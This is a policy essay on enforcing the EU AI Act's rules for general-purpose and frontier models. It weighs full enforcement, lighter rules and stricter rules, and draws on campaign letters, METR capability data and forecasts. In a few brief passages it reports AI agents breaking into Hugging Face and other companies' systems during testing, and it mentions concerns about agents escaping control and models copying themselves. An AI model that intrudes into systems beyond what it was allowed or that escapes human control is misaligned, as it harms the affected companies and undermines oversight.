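Days before the new powers began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen. The signatories included several members of Parliament and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, according to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia whose director also signed. Bengio had helped write the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

The signatories asked the Commission to make full use of its powers over systemic-risk models. According to The Next Web, they wanted it to act as soon as concerns arose, and to do so "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). They also argued that the credibility of the whole regime depended on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". Donald Trump had recently accused the EU of "robbing" American companies,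 after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". Her group wanted its request on record before the first decisions so that it would not look like criticism after the fact. The reasoning is plausible, because a company deciding how much to spend on evaluations will look at what happened to others that spent little. If nothing happened to them, the duties are voluntary in practice. An early penalty could change the behaviour of companies the AI Office never investigates.

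Touzet wanted the Commission to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". Risto Uuk, who edits the newsletter cited above and works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, similarly told The Next Web that companies should prevent harm rather than wait to correct it. The Act allows for this because the duties in Article 55 apply whether or not an accident has happened, so careless testing can be a breach even if the model never harms anyone.

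### The letter of November 2026

The second letter went to the European Council, the body of heads of state or government that sets the EU's political direction. Three think tanks, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, organised it, and Russell signed again, along with two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. Writing after a summer of incidents, they argued that the year had brought what Uuk's summary calls a "seismic shift" in systemic risk. By then the Commission had sent its first information requests and put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

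The signatories made three requests:

- The EU should enforce the Act and the Code fully. If a company's answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission should be ready to evaluate the model itself, and then to fine the company or take the model off the market.
- The EU should build the capacity to check what providers say, for example about their use of compute and their evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations.
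- The EU should support an international board for AI that Canada has proposed.

The first request goes further than the Commission has gone in public. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Dialogue can achieve a lot, but in July the campaigners had asked for a regulator that companies expect to impose penalties, and in November they set out the steps that should follow an unsatisfactory answer.

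The second request concerns a weakness in the present arrangements, but much of the remedy is staff, computing power and expertise, which the EU can pay for without amending the Act. Before the European Council's first meeting devoted to AI, Finland and Estonia made similar requests, asking for EU measures to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

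### Reopening the law could weaken it

Campaigners made this argument well before the Commission could enforce anything. In July 2025 a coalition defended the Act as an important safeguard for fundamental rights and consumers in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). EDRi is a network of digital-rights organisations. The Commission proposed its amendment four months later. In April 2026 Amnesty International's *Open Letter* complained that the proposal went far beyond the "technical changes" it was supposed to make.

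The amendment only partly supports the argument. It delayed or weakened some duties, as the campaigners had feared, but it also added new bans and left Articles 53 and 55 unchanged.

The next one could be different, because a proposal on frontier models would have to open those articles, and its supporters could not confine the negotiations to the duty they wanted to add. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for these models in 2023, and governments worried about competitiveness could use the negotiations to oppose them again. Whether campaigners should take that risk depends on who holds the majority in Parliament and the Council at the time. An advocate of stricter rules could reasonably oppose a new proposal in 2027 and support the same proposal after the 2029 elections, or the reverse.

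### Companies need to know what the rules are

Virkkunen has said that the Act gives innovators legal certainty. A new law would make signatories redo some of the work they have done to comply with the Code, and the prospect of a new law gives them a reason to delay expensive changes.

Leaving the text unchanged provides only part of this certainty. Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity but doesn't explain what level is adequate. Companies will learn more from the first decisions in which the Commission accepts or rejects a particular company's measures, and from the EU's courts if that company appeals. The need for predictable rules is therefore a better argument for enforcing the law than for leaving it alone. Enforcement also protects companies that comply from rivals that save money by not complying, which may be one reason the signatories of the November letter expected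 their proposals to benefit European companies.

### Few people know where the law fails

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for only four months. It has not yet had to defend a decision on systemic risk in court, and outsiders do not know how well providers' risk assessments stand up to scrutiny. When a provider has tested a model badly, legislation is needed only if the cause is a gap in the law. The cause could also be a vague passage in the Code or a supervisor that did not ask about the testing.

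The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) reached a similar view in June, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. It estimated that Europe had about six months between a frontier capability appearing and an open-source equivalent arriving. It argued that writing a new law would not help in that time because "the legal text mostly already covers this", including foreign providers and the most capable open-source models.

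CEPS also pointed to a limit on both enforcement and legislation. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and the copies have no authorised representative for the AI Office to contact. CEPS gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The Commission could fine such a company but could not recall the copies already made.

Some gaps in the law are visible without first enforcing it, though. Enforcement cannot give a victim of an AI-assisted attack a right to compensation that the law does not contain. The Commission shelved its plans for AI liability rules, and Benifei and his three colleagues describe the result as a legislative gap. One can still favour enforcing the law now while amending it. Benifei also wants more resources and political support for the AI Office, because he thinks the Act correctly anticipated the danger of agents escaping control.

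### Axel Voss's criticism

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, the CDU, has sharply criticized the Commission's pace. He was one of Parliament's rapporteurs on the Act. In September 2026 he told a Politico podcast that the Commission's whole way of working was unsuited to such rapid change, according to Key4biz's *AI, fuoco amico su von der Leyen*. Uuk reported that Voss said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Voss also found von der Leyen's annual speech unambitious on digital matters and said the Commission had been wrong to neglect liability since the start of its term.

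The Commission has answered this kind of criticism only in general terms. Regnier said in September that the Act was in force and that the Commission was applying it and had sent its first information requests. Virkkunen promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. The Commission did send those requests less than four weeks after it gained the power to do so, but Voss was talking about its methods, and a quick first request is little guide to how long a case will take. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal case against X in December 2023 and imposed a fine in December 2025. If a case against a model provider began in January 2027 and also took two years, it would end in January 2029, when several newer generations of models would be in use. A company may improve its practices long before a decision, and the Commission's preference for dialogue relies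 on companies doing so.

Voss's criticism also poses a problem for people who want new legislation soon. He considers the European Commission too slow to enforce the Act, but only the Commission can propose changes to it, and it would have to enforce those changes too.

### What the view has to assume

This approach works only if the present law covers the most dangerous conduct. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. If the Commission's broader reading of the Act is wrong, stricter enforcement will not reach such cases.

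The Commission must also be willing to use its strongest powers against American companies. An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate, given how much Europe depends on American technology. The fine against Google suggests the Commission is somewhat willing, but withdrawing a widely used model would also disrupt the European businesses built on it. If companies believe the Commission will never do more than ask questions, the campaigners' case for relying on the present law fails, even if the Commission interprets the text correctly.

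Finally, lawmakers need enough time to learn from enforcement before their next chance to legislate. Touzet's first three to six months end between November 2026 and February 2027, and a proposal should come by about the end of 2027 if it is to pass before the 2029 elections. The first investigations would therefore have to show within a year or so where the law falls short, and people outside the Commission would need to see the results. They have seen little so far. Regnier said the Act had already made companies hand over information but declined to give details.

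## The case for lighter rules

Many European companies and politicians think the EU regulated AI too early and too heavily, and that strict enforcement would make this worse. They have asked the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act, narrow it or move some of its requirements into other laws, but most do not want to repeal it. They have had much more success in changing the rules for high-risk uses than those for general-purpose models.

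### Who asked for what

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case for lighter rules in *The future of European competitiveness*, his September 2024 report for the Commission. He argued that the EU tries to prevent possible harms by telling companies in advance how to behave, and that the burden is heaviest for small and young technology firms. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators across the member states. His examples included the compute threshold for general-purpose models, which some leading models had already exceeded.

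In September 2025 Draghi called for pausing only the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks. In the same speech he said the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified developers' responsibilities.

In the "stop the clock" letter of July 2025, European business leaders went further and asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to begin a month later. They complained that EU rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. In a submission to the Commission, Meta (2026) says the initiative behind the letter includes more than 60 companies, among them Airbus, ASML, AXA and BNP Paribas. Mistral also signed the letter, and about a week later said it would sign the Code. The Commission refused the pause, and the duties began on time.

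Heads of government mostly wanted to delay the high-risk rules. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025, and France and Germany proposed a 12-month delay that November. According to Meta, twenty governments also asked for a review of all EU regulations to find those that were "superfluous, excessive, or unbalanced". Estonia's prime minister said in February 2026 that Europe had too many rules. Estonia later joined Finland in asking for an EU capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, so a government can want closer supervision of frontier developers as well as less regulation for its own businesses.

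In 2026, industry associations focused on AI in products. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, which a group of associations issued in March, asked lawmakers to regulate AI in machinery, medical devices and similar goods through existing product laws. It did not mention general-purpose models.

| Rules | Demand | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Postpone them | Postponed by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products |
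| High-risk uses | Regulate AI in products through product law | Done for machinery; the Commission must limit overlaps for other products |
| General-purpose models | Pause the duties for two years | Refused |
| General-purpose models | Raise the compute threshold | No change |
| General-purpose models | Narrow the duties | No change |
| General-purpose models | Exempt more open models | No change |

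Virkkunen said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", TRT World reported. The reason for the delay was a lack of standards, which did not affect model providers, so the case for lightening their duties needs a different justification.

### Regulating too early

French President Emmanuel Macron said in a February 2025 television interview, which Meta quotes, that "if we regulate before we innovate, we won't have innovation in Europe". Lawmakers who act before they know which harms will occur may impose the wrong duties, and companies would then pay for precautions that protect nobody. A country that regulates later can learn from other countries' mistakes.

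In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk (2026) disputes the idea that lawmakers were too hasty. Uuk points out that governments began discussing general-purpose models in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and revised the draft as the technology developed. Lawmakers then left the details to the Code so that experts could update them. This answers only part of the objection, because correcting a mistake in Article 53 or 55 itself would still take a new law. But the charge that they acted too early was more persuasive in 2024 than it is after the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

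### Fixed costs weigh most on small firms

A company has to write much the same technical file whether it has ten customers or ten million. Large companies can spread the cost over more sales, so a law aimed at them may protect them from smaller competitors.

ERT and the other associations cite a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized company could spend up to €319,000 at first on a high-risk system and up to €150,000 a year after that. They also cite a 2025 study for the German AI Association that put the initial cost at €600,000, including certification and staff. The study estimated that this would cut such companies' profits by 30 to 40 percent.

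Those figures are for high-risk systems. The rules for models already take more account of size, since a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has to document only its modification. The expensive duties, in Article 55, apply to systemic-risk models, and training a model above the compute threshold costs millions of euros in computing alone. A company like Mistral is a harder case, because if its model passes the threshold, it has the same four duties as OpenAI but much less revenue to pay for evaluators and security. That is a reason to adjust the threshold or simplify the procedure for smaller developers, but not to lighten the duties of the largest ones.

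### Overlapping laws multiply the costs

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an association of technology companies, described EU digital law as a "spaghetti bowl of regulation" and wanted a competitiveness check before any new legislation. Manufacturers complain that they have to prove the same product is safe under two or three laws. For model developers, the AI Act overlaps mainly with copyright law and the GDPR, which applies when training data contains personal information. The associations in the March statement asked for clearer rules on how companies can use data to develop AI under both the GDPR and the AI Act.

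The best reply to the case for lighter rules, which comes partly from business, is that the main alternative to one EU law may be 27 national ones. The World Economic Forum's *Why targeting specific industry needs can make Europe an AI powerhouse* (2025) counts the harmonisation of rules across the EU as an important benefit of the Act. Meta calls Europe's failure to create a single digital market its primary challenge, and blames fragmented regulation for much of it. If the EU repealed its rules for models, national governments could write their own. Italy passed an AI law in 2025 even though the Act was already in force. The Commission is now working with member states on a pact to stop them from adding national requirements that bring back burdens the EU has removed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens*.

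Moving AI rules into product laws could also be worse for model developers than for manufacturers. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package AI* (2025) proposed that the Commission introduce AI requirements through those laws where necessary. A machine maker would then deal mainly with the law it already knows, but a company that supplies one model to makers of machines, medical devices and radio equipment could face different requests from each.

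### Unclear duties delay launches

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, Joel Kaplan argued that it would hold back frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them. He also cited the stop-the-clock letter. His complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis. The Code calls for outside evaluators, which the Act does not expressly require, and adds a commitment to reduce the risk that a model reproduces protected works. The Commission can reply that broad duties need some interpretation and that Meta is free to comply in another way, but Meta then cannot know in advance what the AI Office will accept.

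Meta says that regulatory uncertainty delayed its AI assistant in the EU by nearly 18 months. The assistant launched there in March 2025 and could only handle text. Meta also says it waited a year to train its models on public data from its own services. After a complaint by the privacy group NOYB and questions from the Irish regulator, the case went to the European Data Protection Board, which by Meta's account eventually approved the legal mechanism the company had originally proposed. If that is right, the year's delay brought Europeans very little benefit.

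But that dispute was about data protection, and the assistant launched more than four months before any duty on general-purpose models applied. At most, these delays show that uncertainty about EU law can slow a launch, not that Articles 53 and 55 have done so.

Uncertainty is also a reason to write clearer rules, though not necessarily fewer. Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), on the EU's proposed changes to data law, argues that markets without clear rules favour incumbents, which can absorb uncertainty as a cost of doing business. Changing a law creates uncertainty too. In Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, firms complained that the EU's simplification drive was itself too slow, costly and complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*).

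### Regulating other people's technology

In 2025 the United States produced 59 notable AI models, China 35 and Europe, including the United Kingdom, two, according to the November 2026 industrial AI blueprint, as reported in Max Valle's *Intelligenza artificiale industriale* (2026). The EU therefore mostly regulates models developed elsewhere. A developer can release a model late in Europe or withhold it, and a criminal in another country can still use it to attack a European hospital. Europeans would then lose the model's benefits but still face much of its risk. This is a serious argument for lighter rules even if complying with the Act costs little.

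The strength of the case for lighter rules depends on whether developers are willing to give up the European market. So far Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice. A developer that finds a dangerous capability during an evaluation for the EU will often fix it for all its users, so Europe's rules can make a model safer in other countries too. Europe's dependence on foreign models also makes information about them more valuable. A European company that builds its product on an American model cannot see how the model was trained, but Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer to give the company some of that information.

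Lighter rules alone would not give Europe leading models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, Julia Tréhu and Adrienne Goldstein of the German Marshall Fund reported that the Act was unlikely to explain much of Europe's lag because many of its provisions had not yet taken effect. They pointed to fragmented capital markets, energy costs and access to computing power, among other obstacles.

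### What lighter rules for models would involve

Raising the compute threshold is the easiest of the three changes because the Commission can do it with a delegated act. Lawmakers meant the threshold to catch leading models, so Draghi's observation that those models had already passed it is a weak criticism. A fixed threshold is a problem because it catches more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. A higher one would help smaller developers most, and it would reduce safety only slightly, provided that the Commission designated any unusually dangerous model below it.

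Narrower duties are harder to achieve. The 2027 review of the Code could remove requirements that go beyond the Act, but removing anything written in Article 55 would require a new law. A shorter Code would also give companies less of the legal certainty they want.

Some requests for lighter rules are about which systems the rules should cover. During the negotiations on the new ban on AI-generated sexual images, CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, warned that broad wording could cover ordinary image-editing software, and asked lawmakers to treat general-purpose tools with legitimate uses differently. Parliament's negotiating position excluded systems with effective safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute newsletter, so lawmakers have been willing to consider such requests.

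The third change would exempt open models even when they pose systemic risk. DIGITALEUROPE has asked the EU to support open-source contributions in general. Supporters of an exemption can argue that a developer who gives a model away may earn nothing from it to pay for compliance, and cannot monitor or withdraw copies on other people's computers. But a developer who cannot recall a model has more reason to test it before release. A blanket exemption would also cover the most capable open models from China and the United States, making it a very broad way to help European developers.

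Meeting these demands would not benefit all businesses equally. The manufacturers behind the March statement mostly buy models or build on them. If the EU stopped requiring model developers to provide documentation, some of the work and legal risk would move to the developers' European customers.

### What this camp wants next

The Commission's wider review of digital law, the Digital Fitness Check, may give critics another chance to seek lighter rules. The Commission does not appear to have published its conclusions yet. In its March 2026 response to the review, Meta asked for a halt to new digital laws until the EU has reviewed and reformed the existing ones. It also asked for a binding "innovation and growth duty" for all digital regulators. If that duty covered the AI Office, the Office would have to consider growth when deciding whether to restrict a model, even if Articles 53 and 55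 stayed the same. A paper from the German industry federation BDI, also titled *Digital Fitness Check*, calls the recent digital packages "a first necessary step" and asks for further targeted amendments.

The Commission plans to propose a digital package on simplification and copyright in the second quarter of 2027, according to techUK's *What the European Commission 2027 Work Programme means for UK tech*. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen intends to continue the "deep cleaning" of digital legislation described in the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*. Neither announcement commits the Commission to lighter duties for model providers. The copyright part of the package could add to those duties, since the Commission has been consulting on how AI developers use protected works.

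The industrial AI blueprint sets four conditions for its plans: simpler regulation, better data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). Max Valle summarizes simpler regulation as clarifying how the main laws apply to industrial AI and concentrating on the risks that matter. That is closer to a request for guidance than for repeal, and certification could add work for model developers.

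Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, wrote the blueprint with a working group. The blueprint does not bind the Commission, which will review progress in March 2027, according to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026). Critics see a conflict of interest in Snabe's ties to Siemens, which had lobbied on the Act. The Commission says it assessed the matter but has not published its findings, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*.

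The August 2027 deadline for older models is the only deadline for general-purpose models that can still be postponed. A proposal made in spring would have to pass very quickly, but this is possible for a simple delay. ERT and the other associations point out that the Commission proposed postponing some sustainability duties in February 2025 and Parliament approved the delay on 3 April. But postponing the 2027 deadline would bring limited relief, because developers will have replaced many of the older models by then.

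## The case for stricter rules on the most capable systems

Some researchers and campaigners worry that the EU designed its AI Act for an earlier generation of AI, while many businesses think it regulated too early. Lawmakers wrote the Act between 2021 and 2023, when the best models could hold a conversation and write short programs. Advocates of stricter rules argue that the Act's duties are too weak for systems that could outperform leading scientists or break into well-defended networks, and that such systems could arrive before the EU has reviewed the law.

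### Capability is moving faster than the reviews

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

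The table shows where that rate would lead by the time of the EU's main reviews, counting 40 hours as a working week.

| Date | What happens | Time horizon if the rate holds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Latest METR results | 27 hours |
| About July 2027 | First review of the Code of Practice | About 120 hours, or three working weeks |
| 2 August 2028 | Commission reports on the AI Office and on supervision | About 1,400 hours, or eight working months |
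| 2 August 2029 | General review of the Act | About 14,000 hours, or more than six working years |

These figures are calculations, not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. With a doubling time of five months, the figure for August 2029 would be about 2,400 hours, or a little over a year of work.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On this forecast, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive at least seven months before the August 2028 reports and at least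 19 months before the general review.

The group moved its dates mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had put the chance of such an AI-driven acceleration by November at under 4 percent, even in its most aggressive model.

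If these forecasters are right, the EU must act sooner than its own schedule calls for. Even a law proposed in December 2026 and passed at the record speed of this year's amendment would not enter into force until August 2027.

### The Act has one tier for everything at the top

The Act has no separate category for AI that matches or surpasses humans. Its top category is general-purpose models with systemic risk, which would include a model that could replace a whole research department as well as the best chatbots of 2025.

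The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cover the dangers that worry supporters of stricter rules. Its recitals give examples such as unintended problems of control, easier access to biological weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. A superhuman model would count as having high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines these by comparison with the most advanced models.

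Other parts of the definition fit less well, because the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread along the value chain. A flaw in a model that thousands of companies build on fits that description. The risk from a model that its developer never sells and uses only to design better models fits less clearly. The acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased models of this kind, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before release.

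The bigger weakness is that the same four duties apply to a model that barely qualifies for the tier and to one that surpasses every human expert. Article 55 requires both providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but does not specify what they must do if they cannot mitigate them. Only the Code calls for withholding the model in that case, and it leaves that judgement to the provider. The criticism that the Act was written for weaker systems therefore applies more to its duties than to its definitions.

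### What stricter rules would change

| Proposal | Present rule | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The provider decides, then reports to the AI Office | A new law |
| Outside verification of providers' claims | The Code requires external evaluators, with an exception | A stricter Code, or a new law to bind every provider |
| A duty to slow or stop | Signatories withhold a model if they judge its risks unacceptable | A new law, covering development as well as release |
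| Closing gaps on malicious use | General duties on systemic risk, plus some specific bans | Delegated acts for some high-risk uses, a new law for the rest |
| A more adaptable classification | One tier with fixed duties | Delegated acts for the entry criteria, a new law for further tiers |

If approval were required, a provider would have to submit its evidence and wait for a decision before releasing a model, as a drug company does, whereas now it can release the model first. Parliament and the Council would have to decide who gives approval, on what evidence and within what time. They would also need a rule for updates, since developers change their models far more often than drug companies change their medicines.

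A milder version would be a waiting period, in which the provider would file its Model Report some weeks before release and could go ahead unless the Commission objected. EU merger control works similarly. Large companies must notify the Commission of a merger and wait, but they can proceed if the Commission misses its deadline. A waiting period would address the complaint that Model Reports arrive too late, and it would require much less of the AI Office than approving every model.

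METR's work at Anthropic shows why supporters of stricter rules want outside verification. Anthropic let four METR researchers study its work for 11 weeks, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but readers cannot check the conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such access also depends on company policy. A legal duty would address both problems. Although trade secrecy is a good reason to keep evidence from competitors, it does not justify withholding it from a regulator bound to confidentiality nearly as well. A company also could not end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

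A duty to slow or stop development would be the most radical change. Lifland and colleagues would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In EU law, the duty could take effect when a model reached a defined capability, such as doing most AI research without human help. The provider would have to stop further training or internal use of the model until it had shown that it could control the model. The Act contains nothing comparable. A rule that applied only on release would not address the feared acceleration, which would happen inside the company.

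Some developers now want legislation too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a second essay on "pacing the frontier", which lists five elements he thinks AI legislation needs.

### Two critiques of the Act's design

*Risk without borders*, a paper from the Madrid think tank Real Instituto Elcano, checked the Act against nine ways of using AI to cause harm deliberately. It found that the Act extensively covers only one, state surveillance and oppression. The Act partially covers disinformation, abusive content, fraud and cyberattacks. According to the paper, it does not directly cover the other four: biological and chemical weapons, rogue AI that someone releases on purpose, autonomous weapons, and the concentration of power.

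Lawmakers left many of these gaps on purpose, because acts such as making a biological weapon or running a scam were already crimes and they did not want to regulate the same conduct twice. Elcano replies that AI makes such crimes easier and more tempting, so the threat of prosecution deters fewer people. It also criticises the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which lets companies argue that they could not have expected a particular harm. OpenAI has argued in court that using ChatGPT for self-harm was misuse for which the company was not responsible.

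The gaps are narrower than this list suggests. The Code covers weapons risks, loss of control and cyber offence, at least for its signatories. The 2026 amendment, which came after Elcano's analysis, bans AI systems that make sexual abuse material. Military uses are outside the Act because defence is a national responsibility, so a review of the Act is unlikely to change that. The rules do leave out the concentration of corporate power.

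Elcano recommends using the scheduled reviews to close the gaps, and suggests adding uses such as persuasive AI to the high-risk list through delegated acts. That would only partly work, because a delegated act can add a use only within an area that is already listed. The list includes systems meant to influence how people vote, but covering a chatbot that manipulates lonely customers into spending money would probably require a new law.

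In *Is the EU AI Act future proof?* (2026), Defossez and Napier, legal scholars at Northumbria University, praise the Act's technology-neutral definitions and central AI Office but criticise it for putting changing systems into fixed risk classes. A system that was low-risk at launch can become dangerous later without changing class. Rigid thresholds also give developers a reason to stay just below them, and authorities end up responding to problems only after they happen. Defossez and Napier expect the Act to need continual amendment to stay relevant.

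This criticism applies better to particular uses of AI than to general-purpose models. For models, the Commission can adapt the top tier through designations and delegated acts, though only by changing which models are in it. A more adaptable system would have several levels with increasingly strict duties, and would move a model up when new tools or further training made it more capable. The Code already makes providers define such levels for themselves. A new law could have a public authority set them instead.

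### What von der Leyen said about pacing the frontier

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave this camp its most prominent support in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026. She told Parliament that models in development would "allow hacking on a level we never thought possible" and would soon be in the hands of adversaries. She also warned about self-improving models, saying the heads of the most advanced companies were telling the EU that it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models. To pace the frontier." Since the developers themselves were giving this warning, she argued, Europe should be just as direct about it.

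Von der Leyen committed to less than the pause that Reuters said she backed. She said she would invite the main AI labs to discuss how the EU could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", but gave no date for the meeting, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She also promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models, verification, early warning and security. She called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place" and announced no change to it. She did want a new law for online services used by children, which would require platforms to prove that they were safe.

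Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed von der Leyen's directness but said that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*, 2026). He also wanted a credible answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under meaningful human control. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that members of Parliament gave her vision a mixed response and that sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe.

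As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have proposed legislation on pacing or announced that the meeting with the labs had taken place. EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November, with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among their guests. They talked about international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). European Council President António Costa said the EU's experience with the Act would help it shape international standards. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

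In a video message on 3 December, von der Leyen called for clear rules and human control, but spoke mostly about getting European businesses to use AI, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026). So far she has supported a voluntary slowdown by companies.

### Nobody agrees where the danger begins

A law that requires a company to stop at a certain level of danger must define that level, and the available measures are poor. OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which shows how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it for a particular role. This may help measure general progress, but two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a weapon. Even with close access, researchers at METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence on acceleration. A badly chosen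 limit could stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

Advocates can reply that providers already draw this line themselves under the Code. A public authority would find the decision no easier, but it would not profit from the release. Drug regulators also weigh the evidence and judge whether the company has made its case, rather than relying on a single number.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer could amount to a ban if the standard is strict, because nobody can prove that a model will never escape control. Some advocates might want that for the most extreme systems, but they should then defend it as a ban. For other models, the law would have to say which tests and safeguards are enough, and Article 55 does not specify them.

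### Approval could protect the companies already in the lead

Approval would be a fixed cost, so it would weigh most on small companies. Companies with models already on the market would keep earning money while their rivals waited for approval. Some critics are also wary of taking the idea from a leading developer. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute told Soares and Jahangir that she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's language in von der Leyen's speech. A slowdown that applies to everyone can benefit the leading companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary one, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

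The law could reduce this problem by requiring approval only for models at the frontier, which would exempt a smaller developer such as Mistral for as long as its models were less capable. Once it caught up, however, it would need approval for abilities that its rivals were already selling. The authority could let it rely on comparisons with an approved model, much as the Code relaxes external evaluation for models "similarly safe" to one that complies. Incumbents would still have some advantage, which lawmakers who share Elcano's concern about corporate power should count as a drawback of approval.

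An authority would also need people who understand the models. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface warned after the speech that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate models, builds on itself. An AI Office without enough of this expertise would either delay releases or approve whatever the companies sent.

### The forecasts could be wrong

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates for AI milestones several times. In December 2025 its model put nearly autonomous coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to the Japanese editor 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, had a personal estimate of late 2029 for automated coding. By April 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Seven months later the group expected AI to accomplish a harder task, replacing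 the best human researchers, in 2027.

The benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI completes much shorter tasks than METR's curve implies. At an 80 percent success rate, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If this continues, the figures in the last rows of the table above are much too high.

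In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then speed up until it produced superintelligence, because researchers might not have enough computing power for their experiments. The case for checking companies that automate their research needs only the first claim, while the case for making them stop relies more on the second.

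Advocates reasonably point out that a law can handle the uncertainty about timing by basing duties on what models do instead of on a date. If no model reaches the level that triggers the strictest duties, no company has to comply with them. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan should work whether the critical events happen that year or later.

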